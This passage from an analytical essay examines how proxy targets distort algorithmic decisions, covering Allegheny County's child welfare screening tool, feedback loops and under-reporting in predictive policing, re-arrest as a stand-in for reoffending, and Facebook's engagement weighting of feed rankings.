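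This is good evidence that decision dependency can distort the predictions of a model built on the county's data. It is less informative about the deployed tool, which has a different target and was trained on different cases. The check also treats the agency's removals of children as a sign of real danger, an assumption critics dispute. And a repeat report remains a weak proxy for maltreatment, even if a model correctly predicts whether one would occur if the agency took no action.

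### What screeners did with wrong scores

A screener who hears the call may notice danger that the score misses. A fault in the first version of the software let researchers study this. For some families, the software wrongly read parts of the record as zero, so it showed a miscalculated score.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch. Staff paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of referrals in both periods, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among referrals that the correct score would have placed in the "mandatory" category.

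But staff did not always follow the scores. They investigated 66% of the referrals that the software marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

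Staff could catch these errors because they still had the correct records and had learned to do the job without a score. A fault in the target is harder to notice. The study judged decisions mainly by how well they matched the score the model should have shown, and that score still predicted foster care or another report. Staff who corrected the computer's mistakes may still have made decisions that reflected the error in the target.

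In an early evaluation, some screeners raised a version of the problem when they complained that the tool could not account for families whose situation was improving because of services.

### Racial gaps with and without the tool

The ACLU analysed a 2021 version of the tool and found that it would put 33% of Black households in the high-risk category, compared with 20% of other households. The ACLU blames several design choices, including the use of jail and mental health records and of facts about a family's past that can never change. It twice asked the county for comment in early 2023 and had received none by publication.

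The weaker link between scores and injuries among Black children is a better reason for concern than the higher rate. The higher rate does not by itself show an error, since poverty and other hardships may expose more Black children to danger.

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied how screeners used these scores. According to the ACLU's summary, racial disparities in investigations were smaller than they would have been if staff had strictly followed the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the same study as showing that workers reduced the tool's bias by overriding its mistakes.

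The county defends the tool by comparing it with what came before. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) tracked the gap between Black and White children before and after the launch, and accounted for other changes by using referrals that the tool did not affect. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. According to the county's review, the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removals among investigated families fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points.

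A county-funded evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University also found smaller gaps, with a reduction of 32% for investigations, where Rittenhouse and colleagues found 46%. But it is hard to credit the tool, because the evaluation also found that the rate at which the county opened cases fell by 20% for the referrals the tool covers and by a similar proportion for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score.

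These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Staff with the tool may treat Black and White families more equally than staff did before or the tool would alone. But the studies mostly measure what the agency did, so they cannot show whether children became safer. In the first Stanford evaluation, children whom the county screened out were as likely as before to be the subject of another report, so this one sign of safety did not improve.

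The ACLU also worries about a feedback loop, since the score influences which families the county investigates and therefore which children it can remove. That loop cannot have affected the training data for the original second version, because its developers used referrals from 2010 to 2014 and followed the children until 31 July 2016, before the county began using the tool that August. The loop could affect later versions if developers train them on newer records.

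### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that such a tool can protect children comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial used a similar tool from the same developers, which also predicted placement in foster care within two years. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of social workers could see the scores for some households but not others. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, which the agency did not control.

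The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries and emergencies, into an index of harm. Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, although the evidence for this drop was weaker (p = 0.068). They detected no effect on repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

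Teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the tool, and the tool did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. Yet the children they screened out had less later harm when the tool was available, so the teams must have chosen better in some other way. Judging by their notes, they more often discussed who had custody, the other children in the home and what had recently changed when they had a score. The tool may have helped by saving them time on the family's history and letting them concentrate on the new allegation.

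Grimon and Mills suggest that workers considered how much an investigation would help, as well as how high the risk was. In the notation above, this benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. A child can be in great danger and still gain little from another visit, and the county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year. Even a perfect estimate of the risk without an investigation would not show how much an investigation would help, just as a perfect measure of illness would not show how much a patient would gain from the hospital care programmes. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue more generally that designers should judge such systems by their effect on decisions and outcomes as well as by the accuracy of their predictions.

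The trial therefore shows that a tool with a doubtful target can be useful to people who treat it as a summary of a family's history, but not that its score ranks children correctly. Legal limits prevented the researchers from testing decisions by the tool alone, so they simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. This policy would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the policy did no better than workers who had access to it.

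The findings on race are much less certain, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the tool, Black children with below-average scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two groups were investigated at about the same rate. The tool also seemed to narrow racial and other gaps in harm, but these changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a software problem. The county's 2024 review still relies on the 2022 version, from which it reports a 56% reduction in the gap in injury admissions between Black and White children.

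There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to Pittsburgh. The Colorado teams could ignore the score, while Allegheny's software sets a default for the highest and lowest scores. Grimon and Mills estimated that requiring investigations above a threshold would add little benefit, because teams with the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children who later came to harm. In addition, the researchers chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not the index that combines them.

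### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County still uses the tool. In its 2024 review, the county dismissed as apparently unjustified many of the objections that parents, lawyers and social workers had raised in discussion groups. However, it planned better training for screeners and considered showing them separate scores for different outcomes instead of a single score. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that the county made important choices about procurement and design before consulting the public. The county says feedback from its community meetings influenced the project throughout.

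The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 review describes it more exactly, as an estimate of the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home.

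## Police records as a stand-in for crime

Allegheny County's records could show a child entering foster care only if the county had investigated the family. Police records have a similar limit, because they include a crime only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it. Police forces have used these records to predict where crime will happen next, and American courts use them to estimate who will offend again.

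Critics of predictive policing software usually argue that it creates a feedback loop. The software sends officers to places with many recorded crimes, the officers find more crime there, and the software sends them back because of the new records. Researchers have produced this loop in simulations, but nobody appears to have documented it in a police force that used the software. There is firmer evidence that police records miss more crime in some places than in others, which is enough to distort predictions even without a loop.

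### From a crime to an arrest

A reported crime is one that somebody tells the police about. A recorded crime is one that the police enter in their database, whether a resident reported it or an officer discovered it. An arrest happens only if the police also find a suspect and take them into custody. Each of these measures leaves out some crimes.

Many crimes are never reported to the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a 2018 national survey of American victims in which victims or others had reported 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. The police may also decline to record crimes that are reported to them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware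 Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the White working class. People in racially mixed communities there were also less willing to report crime.

It is hard to guess in which neighbourhoods police records will understate crime. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods in particular reported far less crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. But Akpinar and colleagues also cite a study in which 44% of assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim were reported, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations.

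PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, predicted recorded crime. The company said it used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, so its data came mostly from reports by the public. COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring individual defendants, estimates the chance that a person will be arrested again. Its target depends more on what the police do than PredPol's does, and is therefore a less direct measure of the crime people commit.

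Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the PredPol method. It divides a map into boxes 150 metres wide and estimates the crime rate in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past year of records, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box at times tᵢ. Each crime temporarily raises the risk of another, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. θ is the average number of crimes that each crime triggers, and ω determines how fast this effect fades. Officers get a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

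Only recorded crimes enter the formula. If the police record half of all burglaries everywhere, the boxes will still be in roughly the right order. If they record half in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, boxes in the second will rank too low.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do with unrepresentative police records. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents who match the city's demographics.

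Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents had low incomes and were not White, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The researchers then ran the algorithm on police records of drug crime for every day of 2011. It mostly selected places that already had too many records for their level of drug use. Black people would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate, although drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

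In that result, the algorithm reproduced the bias in the records without a feedback loop. To study a loop, the researchers added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included these extra crimes in the data for later predictions. The algorithm then predicted more and more crime in the targeted places relative to the rest of the city. But the researchers assumed the 20% figure because they had no measurements of how much extra crime patrols would find.

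PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports his response and notes that Oakland did not use PredPol. According to the news outlet The Markup (2021), the study used none of the company's actual predictions.

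The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) responds that the researchers' data included reports that had led to no arrest. It also argues that any police dataset will be uneven because police attention and residents' willingness to report vary from place to place. The researchers are right that leaving out drug crime does not make the remaining records complete. But burglary victims often call the police, while people who buy and sell drugs have little reason to. The 200-fold gap is therefore little help in estimating the size of the error in records of the crimes PredPol did forecast.

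Their estimates also place drug use where users live, although people may use or buy drugs elsewhere. The researchers consider this reasonable because about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and earlier studies found that most drug use takes place indoors. Drug activity away from home could explain part of the 200-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

### Two districts with equal crime

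In an invented example of this loop, two districts have equal crime, but the police have 60 past records from district A and 40 from district B. Each day the patrol goes to the district with more records and finds 10 incidents, as it would have in the other district. After ten days, district A has 160 records and district B still has 40, so A's share has risen from 60% to 80%.

The correct share is 50%, so the error has grown from 10 percentage points to 30. The patrol never returns to district B, so the records cannot show that the districts are alike. The result depends on how the police use the records and where new records come from, as the table shows.

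| How patrols and records work | Records after ten days (A and B) | District A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol always goes to the district with more records | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| Patrol divides its time in proportion to the records | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| Patrol always goes to the district with more records, and residents of each district also report 10 crimes a day | 260 and 140 | 65% |
| Only residents' reports count, at 10 a day in each district | 160 and 140 | 53% |

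If the police divide the patrol's time in proportion to the records, the original error persists but does not grow. Residents' reports slow the amplification but do not stop it. District A still gains 20 records a day and district B only 10, so district A's share would eventually approach two-thirds. If the police used only residents' reports, and residents of both districts reported crime equally often, the original error would gradually disappear.

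### The urn model

Real patrols find different numbers of incidents from day to day. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) account for this randomness by modelling the records as balls in an urn, with one colour for each district. Each day they draw a ball at random, put it back and send the patrol to the district of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn.

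If the districts have equal crime, each district's share of the balls in the urn settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on chance. This final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. A district that starts with 60 of 100 balls ends with a 60% share on average, and about 95% of runs end between 50% and 70%. On average, then, sending more patrols does not correct the original error.

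If the districts differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Let x be the share of balls for district A, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a visit to each district turns up a crime. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

λ_A x / (λ_A x + λ_B (1 − x))

In the urn model, the split of patrols can settle only when each district's share of newly recorded crime equals its share of patrols. When the crime rates differ, this happens only if one district gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%. In the long run, all the patrols go to the district with 11%, although it should get only 52.4% of them.

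In the urn model, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, regardless of which district had more records at the start. The harm is that even a tiny difference in crime leads to this result. This differs from the popular account, in which the software perpetuates past prejudice.

The long-run outcome can also take extremely long to arrive. Without random variation, the same update rule makes the 11% district's number of balls grow in proportion to the 10% district's number raised to the power 1.1. If both start with equal numbers, the 10% district's count would have to grow 58-fold before the 11% district held 60% of all balls, and about 3.5 billion-fold before it held 90%. The process is faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol. When the researchers gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round and used Oakland's estimated drug crime rates, which differed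 more, the simulated patrols all ended up in one district within 1,000 days.

Reports from residents make a large difference. Suppose incidents that officers discover have weight w_d and incidents that residents report have weight w_r, with the two weights adding up to 1. If both kinds reflect true crime, district A's final share satisfies

x = λ_A (w_d x + w_r) / [λ_A (w_d x + w_r) + λ_B (w_d (1 − x) + w_r)]

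With equal weights for reported and discovered incidents and crime rates of 10% and 11%, the district with more crime ends up with 53.6% of the patrols, which is close to the correct 52.4% and far from 100%. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* reports that about 6% of reported crimes come from police at the scene and 80% from victims or witnesses. With a weight of 6% for discovered incidents, the error in this example almost vanishes. It could still be severe for drug offences, which officers mostly have to find themselves.

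The researchers also simulated PredPol's own algorithm, training it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its predictions varied widely from one run to the next instead of settling on one district as in the urn model. Even when the data included many reported incidents, the predictions did not settle at the correct rates.

### Correcting for where officers went

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the police would ignore 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If x is the share of patrols sent to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates, the chance of adding a record is λ_A x(1 − x) for A and λ_B (1 − x)x for B. The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both, so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates.

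In the simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol's predictions close to the correct shares, though PredPol's remained noisy. A police force can apply the correction without access to the software by filtering the data before entering them. But the force has to know which incidents its officers discovered and how likely it was to send a patrol to each district. If patrols always go to district A, as in the invented example, the correction discards every incident they find there and provides no information about B. Coston and colleagues' child welfare estimates similarly required that every kind of family have some chance of being screened out.

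The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents' reports are equally complete everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reports are in fact less complete in some places than in others, and say the correction might fail as a result.

### When victims report at different rates

Akpinar and colleagues studied what happens without that assumption. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia, based on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents in 19 districts. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of people had been victims of crime, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime to the police. The researchers trained one model similar to PredPol's on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day, each model selected the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares of the city where it predicted the most crime.

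The model trained on all crimes chose about the right number of high-crime squares in each district. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén, where only 13% of victims went to the police, about a fifth of the squares it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% did, got 26% too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, had the same problem.

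These errors came from the target. The researchers fitted the same kind of model that had generated the crimes, which kept other errors small, and the simulated patrols did not affect crime or reporting. The predictions therefore reproduced the gap between reported and actual crime, and some areas would have had too few patrols and others too many.

The errors did not consistently disadvantage poor districts. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest, and the districts with too many predictions were mostly middle class or working class. The researchers had no data on race, and they caution that the pattern could differ in another city.

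Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate helped only partly. It gave most districts about the right number of squares, but often the wrong ones, because it could not show which parts of a district had the most unreported crime. To find those parts, a police force would need a separate survey of every small area. Surveys also usually ask where victims live, while patrols need to know where the crimes happened. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) presents a method for flagging areas whose reporting looks unusual compared with otherwise similar areas, but the method cannot estimate how much crime goes unreported.

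### Patrols in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst each produced a map marking the boxes with the most predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know that there were two kinds. The trial ran for a combined 510 days across the divisions.

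The algorithm predicted reported crime better than the analysts did. In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not have its map, 4.7% of the target crimes fell inside its boxes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's boxes and about 1% for boxes placed at random. When officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes for an average amount of time, crime across the three divisions fell by 7.4%. With the analysts' boxes, it fell by 3.5%, which was not statistically significant.

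CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime programmes, rates the programme "Promising" and presents the 7.4% as a reduction compared with patrols based on the analysts' maps. However, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) states that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did. Other trials have had mixed results. According to Akpinar and colleagues, one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of less crime, while one in Pittsburgh reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones.

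Brantingham and colleagues used the Los Angeles trial to check for racial bias in arrests. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not rise in any division. Officers did make about twice as many arrests inside the marked boxes on the algorithm's days. However, the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were similar or lower.

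This is useful evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially unequal than the existing method did, though the researchers included PredPol's founders, who had a stake in the result. The comparison cannot show that either method was fair. If the algorithm and the analysts both relied on the same incomplete reports, they could have made the same mistake, and the comparison would have shown no difference. The researchers had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest, and they acknowledge that the arrests may have been biased.

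None of these trials was designed to detect runaway feedback, and no field study appears to have observed it. In Los Angeles, 97% of the algorithm's boxes in the Southwest division were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. A feedback loop could keep the boxes in place, but so could crime that really is concentrated in the same streets.

Some evidence suggests that the loop would be weak for the crimes PredPol forecast. In Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of hot spots, so the patrols added few arrest records. Patrols may also deter crime, which would reduce the records from patrolled areas. Akpinar and colleagues point out that the software might then move officers away from places where they were preventing crime. This would be a form of decision dependency, which also made the invented child welfare agency alternate between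 two groups of families. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), based on crime records from Baltimore, did not model the effect of police presence on crime, but it warns that biases could change direction over longer periods.

### Predictions in Plainfield

In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, a 2023 investigation for The Markup, Sankin and Mattu examined 23,631 predictions that the company's software made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction named one type of crime in one place. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of that type that someone later reported, a success rate below 0.5%.

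The investigation counted only predictions for places officers had not visited. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that if an officer visits and no crime occurs, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the officer deterred the crime. This precaution was sensible, but it could lower the measured success rate if officers tended to visit the most dangerous places.

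The figure is also weaker evidence against the software than it seems, because crime is rare in any one small box during a single shift. In an accuracy test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm marked up to 40 boxes a day for 117 days, or about 4,700 boxes, and 46 crimes fell inside them. That is a success rate of about 1%, even though the test counted any of three types of crime and the algorithm did more than twice as well as a trained analyst. To judge Plainfield's software, we would need to know how often boxes chosen by an analyst or at random would have been right. The figure does show that an officer sent to a box in Plainfield should not have expected to find a crime.

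Both tests measured success by reported crime, so a model could miss every burglary in a neighbourhood where nobody calls the police without lowering its score on either test.

### Arrest as a measure of reoffending

A risk score for an individual usually relies on arrests because courts have no record of crimes that the police never solved. If one ignores wrongful arrests, the chance that a person with features X is arrested again is

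P(arrest | X) = P(offence | X) · P(arrest | offence, X)

Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of committing another crime. One lives where police make an arrest for half of such crimes, and the other lives where they make an arrest for a quarter. A model that estimates each person's chance of re-arrest correctly gives them scores of 20% and 10%, even though they are equally likely to reoffend. Such models often use past arrests as features too, so uneven policing can affect both the inputs and the label.

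The best-known dispute about COMPAS did not address bias in arrest records. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as White people. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both sides used arrest records to decide who had reoffended. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024) finds that most research on bias in such tools does the same, in effect treating arrests as an unbiased measure of crime.

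Even researchers who study label bias can treat police records as a measure of crime. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added errors to the labels of disadvantaged groups in several datasets, including one on COMPAS, and found that this could do more harm than leaving members of those groups out of the training data. They measured the harm on test data they call unbiased, but for COMPAS those data were the original recidivism records, which already depend on whom the police caught.

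Developers sometimes predict only arrests for violent crime, which seem less open to police discretion than arrests for drugs. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined this using violent offences that police in 16 American states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Whether Black or White offenders were more likely to be arrested, and by how much, depended on the circumstances of the crime. Arrest rates also varied widely between places and types of offence. Re-arrest for violence is therefore still an uneven measure of violence, and no single correction for race would fix it. The data exclude offences that never reached the police.

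Higher arrest rates among people of colour do not always reflect biased policing. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* reports that for certain violent crimes, and to a lesser extent property crimes, they correspond to higher rates of offending in surveys of victims and offenders. The case against using arrests as a label is therefore strongest for offences such as drug possession, where the police largely decide whom to look for.

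Scores based on arrests can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Lum and Isaac describe Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in Chicago. In late 2013, a police commander visited him and warned him not to commit further crimes, although he had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that the department had compiled by analysing locations and arrest data. This case alone cannot show whether a better prediction target would have left him off the list.

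### The law in 2026

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling here means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban could apply to a list like Chicago's if the police relied on profiling alone.

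The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, so European police may still use software like PredPol's. The ban also does not depend on a system's prediction target. A tool that predicts re-arrest can remain lawful if it does not rely solely on profiling, but it may then count as high-risk under the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, though Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify how. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

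The United States has no comparable federal ban, and police forces there have mostly decided for themselves whether to use forecasting software. The Los Angeles Police Department no longer has a contract with the company, and CrimeSolutions lists the programme as inactive. Mic reported that Richmond, California, declined to renew its contract after finding no evidence that the software worked.

Risk scores for individuals remain common in American courts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of the population lives in places that use them before trial. Many of these tools predict missed court dates as well as new crimes. New Jersey adopted such a tool in 2017, and the number of people it held before trial later fell by 67%, but wider reforms make it hard to tell how much the tool contributed. California voters rejected a similar plan.

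In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. The court also required written warnings about the tool's secrecy and the concern that it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, but it did not require a warning that the score predicts arrests.

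## Engagement as the objective of social media feeds

Courts have little besides arrests to show who has reoffended, whereas a social media company logs almost everything its users do, and its engineers decide how much each action counts. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes liking, commenting on, sharing or lingering on a post. The companies say they want to show people what matters to them. But people also comment on things that annoy them, so a feed that treats every comment as a success may show them more of what they dislike.

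Studies of Twitter (now X) support this account for political posts. It is much less clear whether feeds have made people more hostile to their political opponents, and several large experiments found no evidence that they have.

### How a feed orders posts

When someone opens the app, the software gathers the posts it could show and predicts how that person would respond to each. In simplified form, the score of post p for user u is

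score(u, p) = Σₖ wₖ · P(u takes action k on p)

Here k stands for a possible action, and the weight wₖ is the number of points the company gives to that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that Facebook has said its software can draw on more than 10,000 signals.

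The labels for these predictions are nearly perfect because the software records whether someone commented. The target error comes from the weights assigned to each kind of engagement. Nobody can look up how many likes a comment is worth, and a company that predicted every comment correctly would still rank posts badly if it gave comments the wrong weight.

Facebook knew that likes, comments and shares were an incomplete measure. In 2015 Wang and Zhuo wrote, in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, that people often chose not to take any of these actions on posts that were meaningful to them. The company had recently started counting the time people spent on a post as well.

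### Points for "meaningful social interactions"

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's weights comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. They show that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and that personal posts kept declining, as they had for years. Staff never worked out exactly why, but they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends.

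In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people" (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found that Facebook also made the change because engagement had fallen, a reason Zuckerberg did not mention.

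Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how staff built the new metric in just over a month. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was responding than about the type of response, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, rather than how meaningful people found it.

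These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had about five words or more, whether it was kind or abusive. Facebook could multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It used the points to measure its success and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

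The change helped with the company's immediate problem. The fall in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that it mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists looked beyond the engagement data and surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

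### How an argument outranks a photograph

Suppose a woman's feed has two posts to rank, a friend's holiday photograph and a political insult that another friend has reshared. The predictions below are invented, but the scores use Facebook's 2018 weights and assume that interactions between friends keep their full value.

| | Holiday photograph | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 20% | 3% |
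| Chance that she adds an emoji reaction | 4% (love) | 4% (angry) |
| Chance that she writes a significant comment | 0.5% | 5% |
| Score | 0.55 | 1.73 |
| Score if angry reactions count for nothing | 0.55 | 1.53 |
| Chance that she is glad to have seen it | 80% | 20% |

The insult scores three times as high as the photograph, although she is four times as likely to be glad she saw the photograph. Comments account for 1.5 of the insult's 1.73 points. With the other weights unchanged, the insult would still rank above the photograph unless Facebook counted a comment as less than about four likes. The closeness multiplier does not lower the insult's score because a friend reshared the post. If the post had come from a stranger, the multiplier of 0.3 would have reduced its score to 0.52, just below the photograph's.

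News coverage concentrated on the angry emoji, but Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the five-point weight applied to all the new emoji reactions, including love. Angry reactions also seem to have contributed only a small share of the total points. According to a 2020 document, users clicked angry 429 million times a week, love 11 billion times and like 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced about 2 billion points a week, against 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. They could still matter a great deal for the posts that attracted them, but the weight on comments was probably the more serious mistake.

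### Publishers and parties change their posts

Ranking by engagement could also change the posts themselves. Publishers and politicians could see which of their posts did well and write more like them, a case of Goodhart's law.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive material. A BuzzFeed list of things that White people were supposedly guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

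Facebook's researchers looked into it that November and found that BuzzFeed links whose posts had more negative comments also got more clicks. The pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. Their memo predicted that some publishers would chase the extra traffic at their audience's expense.

Political parties described doing something similar. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%, according to an internal Facebook report from April 2019. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

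This amplifies the original error. Suppose the feed shows each negative post to twice as many people as a positive one. If half of a party's posts are negative, they make up 67% of what people see from that party, 17 percentage points more than if the feed treated all posts equally. If the party then switches to 80% negative posts, the figure rises to 89%, 39 points above the original half, even though the feed's weights haven't changed. People who read posts in chronological order would also see the negative share of the party's posts rise, from 50% to 80%.

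The evidence that publishers and political parties adapted their posts to Facebook's new ranking comes mostly from people with a stake in the question. BuzzFeed had reason to blame the ranking because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for the party's own choice of campaign. A security firm counted 43% more insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the Catalan independence clashes of 2017, but the clashes could explain the increase. Still, parties in several countries gave similar accounts of how they had responded, and they had little to gain from telling Facebook that their own posts had become nastier.

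Facebook had wanted some disagreement. According to *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates*, it told publishers that news on the site should be "a place where people can disagree", and that it would demote posts that simply begged for comments. But its points did not distinguish a useful disagreement from a quarrel.

### Warnings and repairs

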